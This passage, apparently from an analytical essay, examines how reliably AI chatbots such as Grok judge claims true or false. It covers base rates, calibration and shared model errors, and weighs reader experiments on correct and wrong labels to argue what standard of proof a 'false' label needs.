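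Grok rarely declined in ordinary use. Wack and Warren studied its replies to requests from January and February 2026, covering 24,439 posts. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed or non-committal answer on 20.0%, and declined or said that it could not verify the claim on only 2.1%. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence, so a speaker whom Grok contradicted would usually have had no specific evidence to respond to.

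### Results on newer models

Newer models do very well on some tests, such as Yang's, but every claim in that test had a known answer, and real requests are messier. Particle's *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* describes a May 2026 test in which Lenz Research compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 1,000 user-submitted claims. The five systems were not unanimous on 672 of them.

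Lenz found that all five systems agreed on only about a third of claims, but unanimity among five systems is a demanding test. If each system independently gave the most common verdict 80% of the time, all five would do so on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of claims. The larger disagreements are more worrying. On about 343 claims, at least two systems were two or more steps apart on a four-step scale, and some of those differences would change what a platform did with a post.

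DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They concluded that reasoning and web search were not enough, and that models needed evidence someone had already selected. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database the most promising approach, but notes that keeping one up to date is difficult. Such a database also helps little with a rumour that nobody has investigated yet.

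Audits that use only false claims can't measure how often chatbots wrongly label true or unproven claims false. In January 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR later ran a test with 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on both tests. To find wrong labels, testers would need to add true claims that sound like propaganda and claims that nobody has yet confirmed.

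Fake evidence can also mislead recent models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models, including GPT-5, were good at rejecting false claims presented alone but much more likely to accept them when they came with fabricated evidence. This is a problem for any rule that lets a speaker meet the burden of production just by supplying a source. A labeller has to check that both the source and any evidence against the claim are genuine.

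### The same system in two different jobs

Suppose a system catches 90% of false claims and clears 95% of other claims. How often its "false" verdicts are right depends on what share of the claims it sees are false.

| Out of 10,000 posts | If 5% are false | If 50% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 500 | 5,000 |
| False posts that it labels "false" | 450 | 4,500 |
| Other posts that it labels "false" | 475 | 250 |
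| Share of its "false" labels that are right | 49% | 95% |

The system has the same error rates in both columns. But when only 5% of posts are false, it makes enough mistakes on the other 95% that most of the posts it labels false are not false.

An automated moderator that scans everything faces the conditions in the first column, or worse ones. If 1% of posts are false, only about 15% of its "false" labels are right. An assistant usually sees posts that somebody already doubts, so its conditions are closer to those in the second column. Wack and Warren found that Grok had called 51.4% of posts true among the 19,042 it had labelled "true" or "false". This estimate depends on Grok's own verdicts, but treating Perplexity's judgements on a sample as correct gave nearly the same figure, 50.2%.

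*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Only 17.8% of the prompts asked it to verify a claim, but about 80% were replies within existing threads, where users choose what to ask Grok about.

By Bayes' theorem, the moderator needs more evidence to conclude that a post is false when false posts are rarer. The system labels 90% of false claims and 5% of other claims "false", so the label is 18 times as likely for a false claim. When half of the posts are false, the odds that a post is false start at 1 to 1, and the label raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. When 5% are false, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same label raises them only to 18 to 19, or about 49%.

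For 95% of a system's "false" labels to be right, the odds that a labelled claim is false must be 19 to 1. If half the claims an assistant checks are false, it needs evidence that is 19 times as likely when a claim is false as when it isn't. If only one in 20 of the claims a moderator checks is false, it needs evidence that is 361 times as likely. If both catch 90% of false claims, the assistant can wrongly label about one in 21 of the claims that aren't false, but the moderator can wrongly label only about one in 400.

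The comparison is slightly unfair to moderators because most posts in a feed are easy for any system to clear, while the posts people ask an assistant about are more confusing. A moderator's clearance rate may be well above the assistant's. The operator should measure this rate on the moderator's own feed instead of copying a figure from a test on claims people already doubt.

A single clearance rate can also hide how often a system mistakes unproven claims for false ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are false, 1,000 are unproven and 8,500 are true. A system wrongly labels as false 1% of the true posts (85) and 40% of the unproven ones (400). It clears about 95% of the posts that are not false, but more than four-fifths of the posts it wrongly labels as false are unproven. On a test with only true and false claims, its clearance rate would be 99%.

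### Confidence and calibration

To check calibration, a tester collects the claims that a system gave, say, a 95% chance of being false and counts how many were false. If 190 out of 200 were false, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 160 were, the system is overconfident, because 80% of those claims were false rather than 95%.

A system that is well calibrated on one set of posts can be badly overconfident on another. Suppose a developer tunes the system in the table on doubted posts, half of which are false, so that it reports 95% confidence whenever it labels a claim "false". If a platform then uses the system to scan a feed where 5% of posts are false, it will still report 95% confidence, but only 49% of its "false" labels will be right. The platform would have to recalibrate the system on a random sample of its own posts before relying on any confidence threshold.

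Calibration can vary by subject as well as by language. A good average could come mostly from easy claims about sports results and hide overconfidence about contested medical claims, where a burden of proof matters most.

Pavlíček and colleagues cite research showing that strong models are poor at declining unanswerable questions and that their stated confidence is unreliable. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that even leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

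### Asking the same question again

A verdict also needs to be stable. If an assistant would have called the same claim true an hour later, its verdict of "false" depended partly on chance. In 2026, researchers at Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable and accurate. No chatbot repeated the misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and one dropped a coherent answer it had given earlier.

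A developer can use this instability by asking a model the same question several times. If the answers split three to two, the verdict probably doesn't meet a high standard of proof, whatever confidence the model reports. In their November 2026 test, Pavlíček and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter model each question five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and took the most common verdict. This raised correct answers from 186 to 196 out of 300 (62% to 65%).

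The improvement was small because the five readings tended to make the same mistakes. If each reading had been right 62% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would have been right on about 72% of claims. Repetition removes random errors but not those caused by a model's training or by misleading evidence.

### Mistakes that many copies share

Different models share some mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Their errors matched more often when both models were accurate or came from the same developer.

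Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence than it appears when the systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all claims are false and that two systems are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and both answer "false", the probability that the claim is false is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second system repeats the first one's answer half of the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability is about 86%. A platform with a 90% threshold should act in the first case but not in the second, and it cannot tell the cases apart from the verdicts alone.

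Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, gave three models the claim that the U.S. Surgeon General had "previously said" that masks did not stop the public from catching the coronavirus. AVeriTeC lists the claim as true. The models received a newer article explaining that in early 2020 the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from wearing masks, and that officials later reversed this advice. All three models wrongly called the claim false, although the reversal did not change what the Surgeon General had said earlier.

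Eldifrawi and colleagues treated this case as a dataset error because they considered its evidence out of date. They planned to remove 57 such cases from AVeriTeC's 500 test claims and report results with and without them. Three human reviewers examined 100 similar cases and largely agreed that the newer evidence was better, so many of the removals may be justified. But newer evidence can still lead to the wrong verdict. If researchers delete the claims on which several models unanimously disagree with the official answer, they may delete claims that all the models got wrong, which would make the remaining score too high.

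Shared mistakes matter more for AI than for human fact-checkers because one model can do the work of thousands of people. A hundred fact-checkers who each misjudge 5% of claims will often misjudge different ones, so a speaker who loses with one may win with another. Copies of the same model are likely to misjudge many of the same claims, so appealing to another copy gives the speaker little protection. A platform that uses AI to review appeals should at least use a different model with different evidence, and have a person review appeals of the harsher penalties.

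### Breaking news

AI systems have the least evidence when a story has just broken, and that is often when people ask. Wack and Warren found that Grok's median reply time in early 2026 was 59 seconds. They also found 968 posts that had both a request to Grok and a visible Community Note. Only 55 of them showed the note when the first user asked, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

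During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compared the 312 answers Grok gave when users asked about the video 353 times. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Afterwards, Grok cited the note 67 times to reject the video and became more accurate, but it still sometimes called the footage real.

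When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it called the footage authentic, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports showed that there had been strikes, but not that this video was genuine.

Grok did much better with a rumour that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was secretly working for Israel and had found safety there. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its answers, which consistently said that Grok could not verify the rumour. "Unsupported" was the right verdict because there was no conclusive evidence either way. Grok may have done better here because a model can check whether any news outlet has reported a claim, but has no comparable test for a convincing fake video.

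Later evidence is mixed. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* described similar failures. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the conflict Grok sometimes missed manipulated material, but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. A published fact-check does not guarantee a correct answer, though. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had repeated false claims about images, wars and the royal family, both before and after it published articles about them.

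Grok also depends on people continuing to check claims. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends. AI writers have since increased the number of notes. But when Grok cites an AI-written note, it may be relying on a system that used the same early reports and made the same mistake, and the volunteers who rated the note may be the only independent check.

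## What wrong labels and missed falsehoods do to readers

The strength of evidence needed for a "false" label should depend on whether wrong labels or missed falsehoods do more harm. If readers ignore wrong labels but act on missed falsehoods, there is a good case for labelling on thin evidence and making speakers prove their claims. Labellers should have to prove falsity if wrong labels persuade people to reject true claims and missed falsehoods rarely have consequences. The harms in the cost formula have so far been invented, but experiments on readers provide some real figures.

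### Correct labels

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 online experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Each person judged a mix of true and false news posts. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts, and the rest saw no warnings. In 10 experiments people rated how accurate the posts were, and in 11 they said whether they would share them, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

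The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 30% of readers would believe a headline without a warning, about 22% would believe it with one. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Perhaps the warnings still affected these people because they respected fact-checkers' skill but disliked their choice of targets, or because they feared looking foolish if they shared something marked false.

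This is good evidence that correct labels work, though survey participants probably look at each headline more carefully than people scrolling through a feed. Martel and Rand disclose that Meta and Google have funded some of Rand's other work. Their experiments put warnings only on false posts, so they measured the benefit of correct labels but not the harm of wrong ones.

In a sharing experiment reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), a "FALSE" stamp cut the share of people willing to pass on a headline from 33.7% to 16.7%, even when the headline suited their politics. An older worry was that corrections would backfire. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler found that correcting a false statement about weapons in Iraq increased belief in it among strong conservatives, but later studies failed to find similar effects, as *The Implied Truth Effect* points out.

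### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested what happens when an AI system supplies verdicts and some are wrong. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. Twenty of the headlines were true and twenty were false, and half of each group favoured Democrats.

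They then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's answers, some could click to see the answers, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. The table compares people who had to read its answers with people who saw only the headlines.

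| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

Wrong labels therefore did measurable harm, while correct "false" verdicts brought no clear benefit. This may differ from Martel and Rand's result because ChatGPT answered in a paragraph of text, which is easier to skip than a warning label. Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

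The human fact-checks widened that gap by 18.1 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines. But they were correct about every headline and included comments on the publisher's reliability, so authorship was not their only difference from ChatGPT's answers. The researchers also added the human fact-check group a year later, at reviewers' request.

When ChatGPT correctly judged a headline false, people who chose to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. They may have chosen to see answers about headlines they already believed, so this does not show that the answers misled them.

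The two harmful effects on belief rest on only four headlines in one case and two in the other, so they may not hold for other claims. The researchers also used an old model with no web search, collecting its answers in time for an experiment in March 2023. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

### A newer model with web search

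He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran two experiments with a much stronger system, GPT-5.1 with live web search. Their 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One version used left-leaning news sources and the other used right-leaning ones, and both also cited fact-checkers where possible. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

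The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the version and the experiment. Correct verdicts helped people with both kinds of headline, but people also believed the wrong verdicts.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
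| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "false" verdict from the chatbot lowered trust in a headline slightly more than a correct one did. This may be partly because people initially trusted true headlines more, so they had more trust to lose. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that a correct "true" verdict helped less when both the headline and the chatbot seemed far from the reader's views.

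These figures are less reliable than they look. Nobody assigned the mistakes at random, and the chatbots probably made them on the more confusing headlines. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may also come from asking people again. But the correct verdicts improved people's judgement, as Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts did in the experiment by Renault and colleagues.

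Uncertain verdicts on false headlines had opposite effects in the two studies. ChatGPT's doubts made the headlines more believable, whereas a verdict of "Unverifiable" made them less believable. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, which readers could take as mild encouragement to believe the claim. A formal verdict of "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. Its effect on false headlines is encouraging for labellers who want to use "unsupported" in place of "false", but in the first experiment "Unverifiable" also reduced trust in true headlines, by about two-thirds as much as a wrong "false" did.

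He and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people also follow wrong labels from sources other than chatbots. Someone could exploit this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes Hameleers and Marquart's finding that malicious labels can make authentic content seem less credible.

### Effects on posts without a label

Labels can also make unlabelled posts seem more credible, because readers who know that somebody is checking for falsehoods may assume that those posts have passed. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect.

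In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a notice on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. Perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the notice and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. This side effect on headlines without the notice was statistically significant but tiny.

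The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would share. This time, three-quarters of the false headlines carried the "FALSE" stamp. People were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. When some were stamped, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

If these effects stayed the same however many falsehoods the labeller caught, labelling fewer than about a third of them would increase the sharing of false headlines overall:

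share labelled × 13.7 = share not labelled × 6.4, so the break-even share is 6.4 ÷ 20.1, or about 32%

The side effect should shrink when labels are rare, because readers can then infer very little from a missing label. Suppose half of all posts are false and the labeller makes no mistakes. If the labeller catches three-quarters of the false posts, an unlabelled post is 80% likely to be true. On X, Wack and Warren found a visible Community Note on only 7% of the queried posts that Grok had judged false. At that rate, an unlabelled post is about 52% likely to be true, so readers have almost no reason to trust it more. By contrast, participants in the second experiment knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

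To test a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues kept the "FALSE" stamps and also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". People were then slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines had stamps. The "FALSE" stamps worked as well as before.

Few labellers tell readers when a claim is true. Wack and Warren calculate that 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". X lets contributors write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but its software never displays them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than notes calling posts misleading.

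Confirming true claims matters because readers already lean towards doubt. In their 2025 meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The bias had a standardised size of 0.23 in studies that showed headlines alone and was about twice as large when the headlines came with pictures.

General warnings about misinformation can strengthen this doubt. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. Even a small loss of credibility matters when most news is true. If 95% of stories were true and a warning made people reject an extra 5% of both true and false stories, they would reject 19 more true stories for every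 additional false one.

A milder approach is to remind people to think about accuracy, which requires no verdict and so no burden of proof. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports on a test that ran such reminders as advertisements. They reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.6% among Facebook users who had shared some before, and by up to 6.3% among similar users on Twitter. The evidence is mixed, however. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* describes a replication that found no effect with 701 people, then a small effect after the researchers added 882 more.

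### Which falsehoods lead to harm

The experiments measure belief, but most people who believe a false headline do nothing about it. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, asks which false claims lead to injuries that others can verify, such as illness, violence, financial loss or distorted public policy. His method grew out of a study of 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. He compared those that had contributed to harm with similar claims that had not, and arrived at three questions:

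- Would somebody who believed the claim misunderstand something important? Getting the type of aircraft wrong in a report of a crash would not matter.
- Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?
- Are those people able and motivated to act on it?

The number of people who must believe a falsehood before it does harm varies widely. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story, that powerful people were abusing children beneath a Washington pizza restaurant, and one of them attacked the restaurant. A consumer boycott, by contrast, needs thousands of participants to do damage. A few falsehoods do harm even if nobody believes them, for example by distressing someone who has suffered a trauma.

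Labels that change equally many minds can therefore prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose 100,000 people see a false post saying that a medicine is unnecessary, and 20,000 would believe it. If a label has the effect Martel and Rand measured, about 5,500 fewer will believe it. If one in a thousand of those people would have stopped taking a medicine they needed, the label protects five or six people. A label on a false report that a singer has died might change as many minds without protecting anyone.

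This supports the third position, but it doesn't show how often missed falsehoods cause harm. The 250 claims are not a random sample, because fact-checkers had already selected all of them. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the method since 2024, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison concluded that it can help fact-checkers focus on urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that different people may apply it inconsistently, and he wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what later happens.

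Labellers could ask the same questions about their own mistakes. If a platform marks a true warning about contaminated baby milk "false", parents may believe the label and keep using the milk. In Cunliffe-Jones's model, calling an accurate claim false adds slightly to undue distrust, but some wrong labels could do more specific damage.

### Costs that these experiments did not measure

A visible mistake may make readers trust the labeller less the next time. None of the experiments above tested this, but Martel and Rand's results allow a rough estimate of the possible loss. Labels reduced belief by 27.6% on average and by 12.9% among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers. If a scandal over a wrong label made everyone as distrustful as that group, labels might lose about half of their effect on belief and a third of their effect on sharing. The estimate is rough because people who already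 distrust fact-checkers differ from other readers in many ways.

The experiments could not detect withheld speech either, since participants only reacted to headlines other people had written. The Court in *Sullivan* inferred the chilling effect from incentives and did not measure it. To measure whether labels deter accurate posts, a platform could warn a random group of users that it labels posts on some subject, then compare how many accurate posts they and other users write about it.

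Delayed research would be even harder to measure. A scientist who sees a hypothesis labelled "debunked" may decide not to apply for a grant, and nobody will know what the study would have found. WHO's denial of airborne spread may have misdirected money and attention, but it was also official advice, and separating the effect of the advice from the effect of the label would be very hard.

### What standard of proof the figures support

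The formula can use measured effects on belief instead of invented figures for harm, if a point of lost trust in a true claim is as bad as a point of misplaced trust in a false one. The third row below compares the effect of *ChatGPT's* wrong labels with that of Martel and Rand's correct ones, assuming that 30% of readers would otherwise believe a false headline. The fourth row uses the effect of human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, which changed belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points.

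| Choice and source of the figures | Harm of a wrong "false" label | Benefit of a correct one | Probability of falsity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" or no label (He and colleagues, first experiment) | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| "False" or no label (He and colleagues, second experiment) | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| "False" or no label (DeVerna and colleagues; Martel and Rand) | 12.8 points | 8.3 points | 0.61 |
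| "False" or no label (DeVerna and colleagues) | 12.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.84 |
| "False" or "Unverifiable" (He and colleagues, first experiment) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| "False" or "Unverifiable" (He and colleagues, second experiment) | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

The last two rows show only the extra harm and benefit of writing "false" instead of "Unverifiable". In the second experiment, "Unverifiable" had more than three-quarters of the benefit of "false" on false headlines and did no harm to true ones, so a labeller would need to be much surer before writing "false". The effect on true headlines differed so much between the two experiments that neither row is very reliable.

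Effects on readers' beliefs therefore support a standard between about 0.55 and 0.85 for a label or a note, but they can't justify 0.95 by themselves. To reach 0.95 from the first row, the total harm of a wrong label, including harm to the speaker, withheld speech and lost trust, would have to be about 15 times the loss of trust that He and colleagues measured. Some wrong labels may do that much harm, but anyone who demands 95% certainty is relying mainly on harms that these experiments did not measure.

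The same is true of anyone who wants a standard below one half. If a missed falsehood were ten times as harmful as the first row assumes, the threshold would drop to about 0.11. A threshold that low could justify a warning about a dangerous claim, but not the label "false". The labeller would also need evidence that people were likely to act on that particular claim.

These figures do not apply to removal, because readers cannot rate a post they never see. The standard for taking posts down therefore has to depend on the harm to speakers and the danger of the claim, not on experiments of this kind.
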